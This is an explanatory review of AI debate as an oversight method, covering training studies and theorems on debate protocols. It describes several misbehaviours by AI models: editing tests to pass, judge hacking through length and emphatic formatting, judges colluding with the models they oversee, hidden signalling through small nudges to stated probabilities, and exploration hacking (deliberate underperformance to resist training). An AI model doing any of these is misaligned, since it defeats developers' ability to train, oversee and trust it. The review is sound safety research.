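In the study's baseline, where the judge saw only Alice's solution, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. A developer without an answer key would see only the reward and would not know when to stop training. Kenton and colleagues therefore care more about whether accuracy stays near its peak than about how high the peak is, and finding that out takes a long training run.

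They also have a safety reason for using debate on ordinary tasks. A coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests that grade its work. If training often rewards this, the model could learn a general habit of ignoring what users want whenever doing so gets results, an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment. Their post describes preventing this as the primary motivation for debate, ahead of training on special datasets about honesty or scheming.

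Some researchers on the theory side, including Jacob Pfau, share much of this reasoning. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), which Pfau co-wrote, argues that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. It also says that AI companies are increasingly likely to train with methods like debate, while little public work has used debate as a training reward. It aims to build an "open, empirical science" of debate training.

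Theorists can still object that a training run on mathematics problems shows only that the answers were right where someone could check them. Kenton and colleagues reduced this problem by using the correct answers only to measure the results, so the training process had no more access to the truth than it would on an uncheckable question. But a model that held back its best strategies, or behaved well only on checkable questions, might produce similar results. "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" calls for a proof for this reason, although it also has no evidence to rule out a model that holds back.

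### Judges have particular faults

The 2018 theorem and the October 2026 protocol both assume judges who make no mistakes. Real judges have specific weaknesses that models can learn to exploit.

One such bias is a preference for long answers. Companies often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and these models tend to score longer answers more highly. Shah and colleagues suggest that people like informative answers, which are often longer, and the reward model learns to reward length instead. Raters who are tired or can't follow the content may also assume that longer is better, which strengthens the pattern. People may also favour whatever they read first or last. They may favour answers that match their own opinions too, which would teach models to flatter them. Shah and colleagues expect new biases to matter as answers become harder to judge.

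Bob won almost every debate in Google DeepMind's early training runs, before the researchers capped the length of his critiques. Even with the cap, he used bold text and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and protocols, debate training produces this sort of judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players. They aren't satisfied with the word limit, because it could stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake.

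*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a different fault. With some pairs of models, the judge checked the proposed answer much less often once a critic joined, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. Researchers could have guessed that a judge might like long answers or trust a critic too much, but it took experiments to show that these faults could decide a debate's outcome.

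Theorists have begun to allow for mistaken judges, as in the UK AISI team's proposal for debates that give an uncertain result when human errors could change the answer. It isn't clear that this would cover judges' preference for longer arguments, which a debater could exploit on almost any question by writing more. Theorists might also say that they can use experiments like these to decide what to work on next, as when the human debates led to cross-examination.

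### Current models as judges of the next ones

In his 2023 slides for *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman presented human supervision "as a source of trust". Google DeepMind researchers now expect AI judges to do most of the supervising. Their best guess is that companies will use current AI systems to provide the rewards for training the next generation.

Kenton and colleagues give practical reasons. A program can't score the quality of writing, taste or open-ended research. People could read the results, but a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), which nobody can read quickly enough to supply rewards. They envision people writing the rules of the debate, auditing the results and improving the rules.

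If companies will use trusted models to oversee somewhat stronger ones, researchers can already test a small version of that arrangement. In the training study, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged a model of the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, which was slightly worse than the judge at the mathematics problems at first but soon overtook it. The 2024 experiments used a weak model as a substitute for a person, whereas this study used one in the role it is expected to have in future. The researchers accept that the study is a much poorer guide to cases where people, or a far weaker trusted model, have to oversee a superhuman system.

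An AI judge could also be misaligned and collude with the model it is judging. Shah and colleagues think testing is especially useful against this, because a colluding judge would have to ignore a particular kind of bad behaviour almost every time. If it ignored the behaviour only half the time, the penalties from the other half would probably train the behaviour away. Developers could therefore slightly alter real outputs to create examples of bad behaviour, and see whether the judge flags them. This would fail if the judge could tell which examples were planted, or if the two models coordinated on a signal that the tests never included.

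Replacing the human judge with a model makes little difference to the theorems, and the 2018 proposal already included a model trained to imitate the human judge. But the safety case relies on the judge being mostly right about the small questions at the end of a debate. If each generation of models judges the next, developers would have to show this again for every new judge, and one judge's systematic mistakes could affect the model that replaces it.

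### What a company would be willing to use

Michael argued that debate would need about as much investment as companies already put into reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training models on people's ratings. Models were not very good at judging or debating, so he expected training to need a lot of human feedback. He thought organisations with plenty of people and computing power were best placed to do it.

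Kenton and colleagues report that debate took longer to reach its best accuracy, partly because they had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the training of two players stable. Only half of each training batch improved Alice's solutions, and the rest trained Bob. One network played both roles, so learning one may have interfered with learning the other, but separate networks would double the memory needed. However, debate's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher than the baseline's, and it didn't collapse afterwards.

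According to 80,000 Hours' summary of Shah's December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he thinks implementing safety work inside a frontier AI company, with its competing constraints, is harder than working out what that work should be. Developers seem likely to adopt debate only if it improves on their current methods at a cost they can bear, though this is an inference from what these researchers have said about costs and production.

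Theorists have also started to measure the resources debate requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) asks how many bits of a debate a judge has to read to reach the right verdict, which earlier theorems did not cover. This number matters most if the judge is a person whose time is expensive. It doesn't include the extra computing power needed for training, which was the main burden in the Google DeepMind study.

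### What the theorems leave out

The 2018 theorem assumes optimal debaters. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan objected in 2024 that "our AI systems are not optimal, and we should not assume they are!" If the AIs that developers train can't refute a lie, it doesn't help that an optimal AI could. But the three researchers gave this as a reason to improve the theory. They were working on rules that would let debaters rely on an AI's shorter version of an argument, and they expected success to influence which protocols they tested.

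The published training experiments still use simpler games than those in the newest theorems. The debates in the Google DeepMind study consisted of a solution, a critique and, in some runs, a rebuttal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also distinguishes its protocol from the theoretical ones. An experimenter could reasonably object that there is little evidence that models can play the theorists' games well. But the Google DeepMind researchers have not given this as a reason for using a simpler protocol, and they may have tried others in unpublished work. The theorists reply that someone should run the experiments, as their own agenda proposes.

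A proof about equilibrium also doesn't explain how a neural network would reach it. Shah and colleagues describe debate training as reinforcement learning over several turns in a game with an extremely complex strategy space. Experimenters can run the training and see what happens, though this doesn't necessarily tell them why. Kenton and colleagues say they can't explain in detail why debate kept the judge's performance stable, or why accuracy levelled off below the level reached by training on the correct answers.

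The two sides have invested differently in the "science of deep learning", which studies why networks learn as they do. In 2024 Google DeepMind's team decided not to invest more in it because the team saw more promising things to work on. The 2025 strategy paper includes it among the long-term research worth funding, but describes using debate to improve the training signal as more promising than understanding and controlling how models generalise. Resolution, by contrast, brought in researchers from Timaeus, who study this question.

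Google DeepMind's most direct criticism of the safety case approach concerns what happens after training. Shah and colleagues distinguish between a model that exploits a flawed reward and one that learns the wrong goal and pursues it in situations unlike its training. Debate is meant to deal with flawed rewards. They use "incentives" for safety cases that infer a model's goals from its training process, and say it is unclear how developers could show that training covered enough of the situations the model will meet. Their plan adds monitoring, limits on what the model can access, and training on cases that cause failures.

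*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses their term for its own argument, which relies on the regular retraining described earlier. It adds that developers could combine the argument with tests of the system's behaviour, such as honeypots, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave when nobody seems to be watching.

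## Can the rules of debate be made to favour honest answers?

A theorem about debate usually has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that a debater who gives the right answer and argues for it honestly can win, whatever the opponent does. Soundness means that a debater who gives a wrong answer loses to an honest opponent, or at least loses often enough for repeated debates to expose the error. The 2018 theorem covers both, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Since 2023, theorists have produced four main results about debates with limited resources, such as the debaters' computing power, the space to write out an argument, or the judge's time. In each, Alice proposes an answer and Bob challenges it.

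### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate is for questions where a person could check the answer by reading a very long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues gave the example of a legal contract in their 2023 paper. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so a model that drafts contracts has to get every passage right, but nobody can pay experts to read every draft during training. The researchers assume that the full argument has polynomial length and that both debaters can predict what a person would say about any step. The simplest version has three rules:

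1. Alice writes out the whole argument.
2. Bob accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement.

Alice writes out every step of her argument, and Bob looks for a wrong one. If Alice is honest, she always wins, because Bob has no wrong step to point to. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and Bob can find it by checking the steps one at a time. This takes him about as long as writing an honest argument, even if Alice spent exponentially longer planning her lie. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Because every step is written out, Alice can't hide the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

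Another version lets human judgements be partly random, because people disagree with one another. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of its methods. She must state the probability that a person would agree the study has a clear flaw, say 3/4. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

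This version also assumes that small errors have a limited effect on the final answer. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most Kδ, for some number K. The number of human judgements needed then grows with K². With K equal to 1, the published rules have the judge test whether Alice's probability is off by as little as 1/600, which takes about 20 million ratings. Constants in proofs like this are often much larger than they need to be, and a version that the researchers checked with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, uses different ones. Still, even a constant number of judgements may be too many to collect in practice.

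The larger problem is how much Alice would have to write. For a programming task, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Asking Bob for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Alice can leave most of her argument unwritten. She splits her claim into a few sub-claims, the debate moves to one of them, she splits that one, and so on until a person can judge what remains. In older recursive debates, Bob chose the sub-claim, which left him open to obfuscated arguments. Under the rules that Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, he only estimates how likely the sub-claims are to be true. Alice then picks one where she thinks he is mistaken and says whether his probability is too high or too low. Her reward is proportional to his error if she gets the direction right.

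Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is wrong by only ten percentage points. If she splits that sub-claim the same way, his next error is about one point. Alice earns almost nothing, and Bob doesn't need to find the false sub-claim.

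But Bob can make the same statement about a sound argument. If all ten sub-claims are true and the main claim needs all ten, he can still say that exactly one is false. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each sub-claim, so an honest Alice gains little by challenging him. Under the rules, this case looks the same as the previous one.

For this reason, completeness holds only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. If the main claim needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, ρ = 10. If it needs only a majority and two thirds of them are true, ρ is about 4, even with hundreds of sub-claims.

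An honest Alice can expect a positive reward against any Bob if she can answer every sub-question herself and has a stable way to split the claim at every level. The rules ensure this by multiplying the stakes by ρ at each level, so that what Alice wins when Bob is finally caught makes up for anything she lost while he was misstating his probabilities. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, the stake is 1/256 for the opening statement and 1 for the final check against a human judgement.

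The soundness guarantee is weaker. For any strategy that Alice settles on, there is a Bob with moderately more computing power who keeps her average reward low unless her answers are right. The proof builds this Bob by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the truth, so nobody could run the procedure, and the proof leaves open whether training would find such a Bob. His size also grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each step, which is a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims.

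An earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one sub-claim is, given others) instead of the probability of each sub-claim taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and are now authors of the paper. The repaired theorem is still sufficient for the 2025 safety case sketch. But the sketch had relied on a proof with an error that the original authors missed, so a developer who wants to use one of these theorems as evidence should first have outsiders or a proof checker verify it.

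### How little the judge has to read

In a February 2026 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits a judge has to read, ignoring limits on the debaters. Their method applies the three rules of doubly-efficient debate to the judge's own calculation. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation the judge would have performed, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the two inputs to that operation and its output. Pointing to one operation among m takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a calculation with a trillion operations.

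The paper also proves a minimum number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads ℓ bits can look in at most 2ˡ different places, even if each choice of where to look depends on the bits already read. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge therefore needs to read about 20. The paper gives 20 as the approximate number for such an input however hard the problem is, but 20 is only the minimum, and the paper's formula adds to it as the judge's calculation grows. Letting the judge make random choices barely lowers the minimum. Proving that some efficiently solvable problem needs even six bits more than the minimum would be a breakthrough in a separate and very old part of complexity theory, so nobody is likely to show soon that judging a debate requires reading many more bits.

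This result is encouraging in one respect, but it counts bits, which are a poor measure of a person's time. "This study has a clear flaw" is one bit that could take an afternoon to settle. The researchers list the number of human value judgements as an open problem, along with debaters whose computing power is limited. The theorem assumes debaters who can solve anything, so it does not address obfuscated arguments.

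### Auditing a sub-claim at random

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 returns to splitting claims into sub-claims, but with simpler rules. Everyone agrees in advance how the sub-claims determine the main claim, for example by majority vote.

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into sub-claims, and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors. If the result is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
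3. Otherwise Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice has to split that one.
4. At the bottom level a person judges the sub-claim that is left, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

Suppose the question is whether most of 99 published papers support some claim. Alice says that 66 of them do, but the true answer is no, so at most 49 do. She must be lying about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the papers, the probability that he picks one she lied about is at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4.

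If Alice says that 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single lie can change the result. Bob's chance of finding it may be only 1 in 50, and he can't do much better than checking them all. Under the new rules he can instead point out that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors large enough to flip the main answer has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition is ρ. In the example with 66 papers, flipping the answer takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights. If Alice is lying, her lies have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of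 them with probability at least 1/ρ. The stability number in prover-estimator debate is the same quantity as ρ.

When Bob lands on a false sub-claim, Alice has to defend another false claim at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. Over d levels she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, so with a sensitivity ρ of 4 and three levels, one run catches her with probability at least 1/64. An honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss shows that something is wrong, and 293 runs catch a liar with at least 99% probability. By comparison, if every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, a full search would cover 99³ final sub-claims.

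| Method | Sub-claims the debaters deal with | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Check every branch | 970,299 at the bottom level | 970,299 |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 970,299 at the bottom level | 1, if judgements aren't noisy |
| Random audit, sensitivity 4 | At most about 87,000, over 293 runs | 293 |

The saving depends heavily on sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 50, the same confidence would take about 576,000 runs. The saving also depends on depth, and with six levels and a sensitivity of 4, the same confidence would take about 19,000 runs.

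### What the newer guarantee adds

Li and colleagues claim two improvements over prover-estimator debate, and both concern what "honesty wins" means.

One difference between prover-estimator debate and the sensitivity rules is the type of equilibrium. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it and responds. Alice commits first, so the strategy Bob needs to beat her depends on hers. If Alice changes during training, Bob has to change too, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating him several times for each update to her. The sensitivity rules have dominant strategies, which do at least as well as any other whatever the other player does. Bob follows the same procedure against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a stable argument wins against every Bob. Li and colleagues expect this to make training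 more stable, which seems likely, though they haven't tested it.

The new guarantee also improves on the older one by covering every question rather than an average over many. For the older theorem to guarantee that Alice's answers are right more than 95% of the time, with ρ = 4 and three levels, her arguments have to be stable on all but about one question in 25,600, and she has to be able to answer the sub-questions equally reliably. Training also has to stop within 1/25,600 of the best reward each player could get. Even then, the remaining errors could fall on the questions that matter most, which is what worries UK AISI. By contrast, the sensitivity rules catch a lie on any particular question with probability at least 1/64 per run.

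The new rules can reward exaggeration when a claim is true but delicate. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim and the limit on sensitivity is 4. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses at once. If she says 66, her overall answer is still right, and Bob picks one of her 16 lies only 24% of the time, so in a single debate she does better by exaggerating. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the honest argument is stable. Letting Alice decline to answer, with little or no penalty, would probably fix the problem, but the published rules require her to answer.

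### Why cleverer rules can't do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better on the same kind of argument while human judgement is treated as an oracle. The result holds even if Bob is honest, works as one with the judge, and the two can see Alice's entire tree of sub-claims and question her as much as they like. The proof counts only their queries to the oracle.

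The proof imagines two worlds in which the oracle answers a few questions differently, chosen so that the main claim is true in one world and false in the other. A checker who asks none of these questions cannot tell the two worlds apart. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the questions can always be chosen so that a checker who asks m questions has a probability of at most m/ρᵈ of asking one that differs. To be right 99% of the time with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, any checker needs at least 63 human judgements. The random audit uses 293, so it can be improved on by at most a factor of about five.

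Any large improvement therefore has to come from dropping one of the assumptions. Theorists have long known that it helps to drop the assumption of a black box. A single untrusted prover can convince a weak checker of any PSPACE result if the calculation is fully specified. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem is false once the calculation includes calls to a black box, which is why they used two competing debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, gives single-prover protocols that work when the calculation tolerates some wrong answers from the black box, or when the black box's answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. Human judgement is unlikely to follow such a pattern, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it. An AI judge does have code, but a proof about what it computes would not help if the judge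 is wrong.

The other assumption is that Bob's own ability doesn't help him. Under the sensitivity rules he does a calculation and then picks at random, which a short program could do. This is closer to a random audit than to the original idea that a clever opponent will see through a lie. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could exploit the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, but they have no answer yet. If a real Bob can often spot the flaw, he will catch lies much more often than in 1 run in 64. The theorem covers the worst case, where he can't spot it, and experiments with models would show how often that case occurs.

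### Do real questions have stable parts?

Theorists expect stability wherever many pieces of uncertain evidence support a conclusion, as in medicine, social science and some legal arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that people should be suspicious anyway of a conclusion that depends on getting each of many fuzzy judgements exactly right. This is a good reason to reject a literature review whose conclusion depends on one paper out of 99, but it is less convincing for other kinds of work.

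In a chain of reasoning where every step has to hold, the sensitivity equals the number of steps. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out had 30 steps or more. With 30 sub-claims per level and three levels, the sensitivity rules would catch a liar about once in 27,000 runs, which is no better than choosing sub-claims at random. The recipe for obfuscated arguments has a sensitivity of 2 at every split, so these protocols leave Bob's chance against it unchanged. The new rules do add a strict limit on sensitivity, which makes Alice lose for arguing this way.

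Contracts, the example that motivated doubly-efficient debate, are also a bad fit for the two later protocols. If one misplaced comma can ruin a contract, then "this contract is sound" requires every clause to be sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for the fuzzier ones. That seems sensible, but it leaves out arguments that are both fuzzy and delicate, such as most claims that a large program has no security holes.

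The wording of a question can greatly change its sensitivity. Suppose an AI agent performs 10,000 actions and Alice says that all of them were harmless. If the claim under debate is that none was harmful, a single lie would overturn it, and the sensitivity is 10,000. If the claim is that fewer than 100 were harmful, overturning it takes 100 lies, and the sensitivity falls to 100. The safety case sketch also depends on sabotage taking many bad actions, so estimating how much damage a few bad actions can do would help with both the wording of the question and the safety case.

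Stability also depends on agreeing how the sub-claims bear on the main claim. In the example with 99 papers, everyone accepts beforehand that a majority of correct papers settles the main claim. If most of a literature shares the same flaw in its methods, each paper may pass a human check, and the debate will reach the wrong answer even if no one lies.

### Honest mistakes

The sensitivity theorem assumes that an honest Alice answers every sub-question correctly and that the human judge is always right. If 1% of her final answers instead differ from the judge's, through her mistakes or the judge's, she loses about one run in 100. Over 293 runs, she has about a 95% chance of losing at least once, so a developer can no longer treat one loss as proof of a lie.

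The developer could compare loss rates instead, but a careful liar may lose as few as one run in 64, or about 1.6%. Telling that rate from a loss rate of 1% with 99% confidence takes more than 8,000 runs. With six levels, the liar's guaranteed loss rate drops to about one in 4,000, and honest mistakes would have to be rarer than that. Doubly-efficient debate deals with judgements that are random in a known way, but leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong on some set of questions.

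This might be the most serious obstacle to using the newest protocol, because both people and current models make mistakes on well over one question in 4,000. Asking several raters each question would remove only the random errors.

### Has anyone run these protocols?

None of the four papers reports a trial with language models or people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real models would need as little reading as the theory predicts. Barnes and colleagues organised human debates in 2019, before any of these protocols, and had debaters argue about one claim at a time. Li and colleagues mention DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for training models on mathematical proofs, in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

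The 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper recommends that experimenters give the debaters different jobs, with one proposing and defending a solution while the other looks for flaws. The Google DeepMind training study already does this. The paper also recommends that the debaters state probabilities, which the study's critic doesn't do. An experimenter could get these probabilities by asking a model the same question many times, or by reading off the probability it assigns to the words "true" and "false". It is unclear whether they would be accurate enough. Accuracy matters because Bob loses reward to Alice if he is badly calibrated and she notices.

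### What a correct verdict leaves free

Even if a protocol always produced the right verdict, debaters could still choose how to argue for it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue study how debaters could use that choice. Suppose Alice is debating whether a bridge is unsafe, and it is. She can win honestly while choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance as the cause, even though the debate is not about the cause.

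In the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate, Alice states a probability at every step. The judge has to allow some tolerance because honest estimates vary. Alice can use this tolerance to signal a hidden fact, by shifting every probability slightly up if the fact is true and slightly down if it is false. If the shift Δ is small enough, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the honest level. The information she conveys grows in proportion to Δ²T over T steps, until the judge could work out the fact completely.

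The published constants make this channel very slow. With K equal to 1, the largest nudge that is safe for Alice under the theorem is 1/2400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. This figure is rough because the theorem omits a constant factor. Any version of the protocol that is practical to run would need a looser tolerance, which would make the channel much faster.

One proposed fix is to let Bob object that Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps, even if no single probability is far enough off to challenge. With W at 100, he could catch a nudge ten times smaller than he could from one step. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while one who keeps nudging by a detectable amount wins less than 1%. The judge has to do more work to check this objection, and the fix is specific to a steady nudge. If Alice alternated up and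 down in a prearranged pattern, the drift would average out to zero, but anyone who knew the pattern could still read the information.

The paper has no experiments. It measures how much a transcript reveals but not whether the judge is misled, and a judge who learns an extra true fact about the bridge hasn't necessarily been harmed. The result matters more if other copies of the model later read the transcript, or if the same judge later decides related questions. The sensitivity protocol probably has the same gap, since Alice chooses how to split each claim and the rules check only whether the result is stable and correct.

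### What would settle the question

The easiest useful experiment needs no training. Researchers could take questions with known answers from several fields, have current models split them into sub-claims, and calculate the sensitivity at each level. If the best arguments usually have three or four levels and a sensitivity below about 5, a few thousand runs would catch nearly any lie. If the sensitivity is near 30, the theorems cover very little of the work people want AI systems to do in that field, and a better protocol would have to get around the lower bound.

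A second experiment would plant lies in the sub-claims and have a model play Bob, choosing which sub-claim to challenge. The theorem gives the success rate of choosing at random. If the model does much better, that would support the original intuition about debate and suggest that the worst case is rare. If it does no better, developers could replace Bob with a few lines of code that choose at random, and halve the cost of training. The same trials would measure how often honest debaters lose by mistake. The random audit works only where that rate is well below 1/ρᵈ.

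Theorists would still need to allow for a judge who is sometimes wrong, as the AISI team proposes, and work out how often the judge can be wrong before honesty is no longer the best strategy. Until then, good results from these experiments won't show whether the guarantee holds where the judge's errors are the main risk.

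## Would training find the honest strategy? What learning theory says

The theorems about debate concern players who already play well. A developer starts with a model that doesn't, adjusts its weights after each batch of debates, and stops when the reward levels off. Irving and colleagues' central claim is about equilibria. Whether training reaches one is a separate question, since an optimal strategy can exist without anyone having found it, as in chess.

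Learning theory studies the conditions under which a learner reaches the right answer from feedback, and how many mistakes it makes first. Theorists have only recently applied it to debate.

### Strategies that training never tries

The argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* has a gap, because a reward that has levelled off doesn't show that training has reached the equilibrium in the theorem. At that equilibrium, neither debater could earn more on average across debates with any other set of weights.

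Even if training doesn't stall, it might be too slow, because a model that knows something by rule of thumb may need an enormous tree of arguments to justify it. The model might also manipulate how training changes its weights, though the paper suggests this is beyond a system that is only slightly superhuman. The paper's main concern is exploration hacking, in which the model deliberately avoids strategies that training would reward.

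Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does. Suppose Bob could refute a false claim that Alice often makes, but would do so in only one debate in a million. Over 100,000 debates, there is about a 10% chance that he refutes it even once. If he never does, the reward levels off just as it would if no refutation existed.

This threatens every guarantee about equilibria, whatever the rules of the debate. Such a guarantee applies only if no change of strategy would increase a player's reward, and here one would, but the model never tries it. Better rules change the rewards for strategies, which has no effect on a strategy the model never uses. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* traces the underlying difficulty to the fact that most economic models fix a player's goals, whereas training can change a model's goals in response to what it does. A model that knows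 this may play to avoid being changed, and then it is no longer maximising the reward that the theorem assumes it wants.

There is some evidence that models can do this. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to underperform on purpose. These models then resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related ones. They also found that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about suppressing exploration when they know enough about their training. The resistance was trained in, so the study shows that it can work but doesn't show that it arises in ordinary training.

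The safety case sketch lists some possible checks. Developers could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, Bob has probably not missed much. They could also sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. Neither check is conclusive. If Alice and Bob are copies of the same model, Bob may hold back during the test too, and a trusted model may be too weak to find the missing strategy. The sketch says developers will likely need methods that look inside the network, and it calls the lack of exploration guarantees a "major gap".

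They are still fairly optimistic because nobody has to define or detect scheming, only check whether a model is passing up reward. But pushing the model to explore more helps only if the reward is right.

### Debate as a repeated game with fixed payoffs

In game theory, a standard measure of how well a player learns is regret, the difference between what the best single choice would have scored over many rounds and what the player actually scored. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, if both players' regret per round shrinks towards zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

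Standard methods for keeping regret low track every available choice. That is impossible in a debate, where a message of only 1,000 bits can take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, give each player a subroutine that looks at the opponent's past messages and returns the reply that would have done best against them. Earlier work had shown that exact best replies aren't enough in general. If the subroutine adds some random noise to the payoffs before choosing, though, a known method keeps total regret over T rounds to about √(T ln N), where N is the number of possible messages. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages and a million debates, that is about 26,000, or 0.026 per debate, ignoring a constant factor. (Rewards run from 0 to 1.)

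They also tried adding noise to real debates on 100 questions about stories, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and judge. Randomising both the debaters' wording and the scores shown to them increased the share of correct verdicts (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because they tried three kinds of noise and the result only just passes the usual 0.05 threshold for a single test. They also didn't train any models.

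The theory is a useful starting point, but it leaves most of the difficulty to a subroutine that finds the best reply to an opponent's arguments, which is what a debater has to learn. The guarantee also covers average play over the whole training run, while a developer deploys the final model. In rock-paper-scissors, two players can cycle through the moves forever even though each plays all three equally often on average.

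Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, assume that most possible messages are useless and that each player has a small, unknown set of r good ones. In their setup, each good message earns more than any message outside the set, whatever the opponent does. Their algorithm starts with one message and keeps adding best replies, all of which belong to the good set. It achieves low regret in a stricter sense, where the player would gain little even from a rule such as "whenever I used this argument, I should have used that one".

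This total regret grows with √(T r³ log r) and doesn't depend on N. With ten good messages and a million debates, the bound is about 0.05 per debate, again ignoring constants. With 100 good messages, the bound exceeds the number of debates, so it guarantees nothing until the run is much longer.

The assumption fits the paper's example, grammatical sentences, quite well, but it doesn't separate honest arguments from dishonest ones. An obfuscated argument is grammatical, relevant and often wins, so it would belong to the good set. Limiting the good set to honest arguments would require assuming that honesty beats dishonesty against every opponent, which is what debate is supposed to establish.

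### Learning what the judge accepts

In both of those models the payoffs are fixed, and the players never have to work out how the judge thinks. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, start from the opposite end. Their debaters know a list of possible judges, but not which one they face. Each round goes as follows:

1. A question arrives, and Alice proposes yes or no.
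2. Alice and Bob exchange arguments.
3. The judge gives a verdict on the exchange.
4. If Alice's answer was wrong, that counts as a mistake, but nobody tells the debaters.

The debaters therefore have to infer the truth from verdicts, and a verdict depends on the arguments as well as on the truth.

Their simplest example repeats a single question. Alice has two possible arguments, and Bob can reply yes or no. One of Alice's arguments is decisive, meaning that the judge gives the right answer whatever Bob replies. If she uses the other, the judge gives Bob's answer. Since either answer could be right and either argument could be decisive, there are four possible judges.

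Alice's best plan is to pick one of the four combinations of answer and argument at random, keep it as long as it wins, and cross it off when it loses. On average, she loses at most 1.5 times before she finds the right combination. How her answers change depends on Bob.

| Alice's current choice | If Bob always agrees with her | If Bob always contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, decisive argument | Wins, keeps it | Wins, keeps it |
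| Right answer, other argument | Wins, keeps it | Loses, tries another |
| Wrong answer, decisive argument | Loses, tries another | Loses, tries another |
| Wrong answer, other argument | Wins, keeps the wrong answer for ever | Loses, tries another |

Always agreeing is an optimal strategy for Bob by one natural standard, minimising his losses in the worst case. In the worst case, Alice makes the decisive argument every time and Bob loses every round whatever he does, so all his strategies are equally good.

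With this Bob, Alice has a 1/4 chance of starting on the fatal combination, so she makes at least T/4 mistakes in expectation over T rounds. Including the runs where she loses once and then lands on it raises the figure to about T/3. These mistakes are concentrated in about a third of runs, where she is wrong forever. In the rest she is wrong at most once.

Lechner and colleagues fix this by having Bob minimise his regret, which counts only his losses in rounds he could have won. Bob then has zero regret if he always contradicts Alice, and agreeing is no longer optimal. Alice makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. More generally, they prove that the number of mistakes never exceeds the sum of the two debaters' regrets. This holds because Alice can only be wrong in rounds Bob could have won, and in each of those rounds one of them has a loss that counts as regret.

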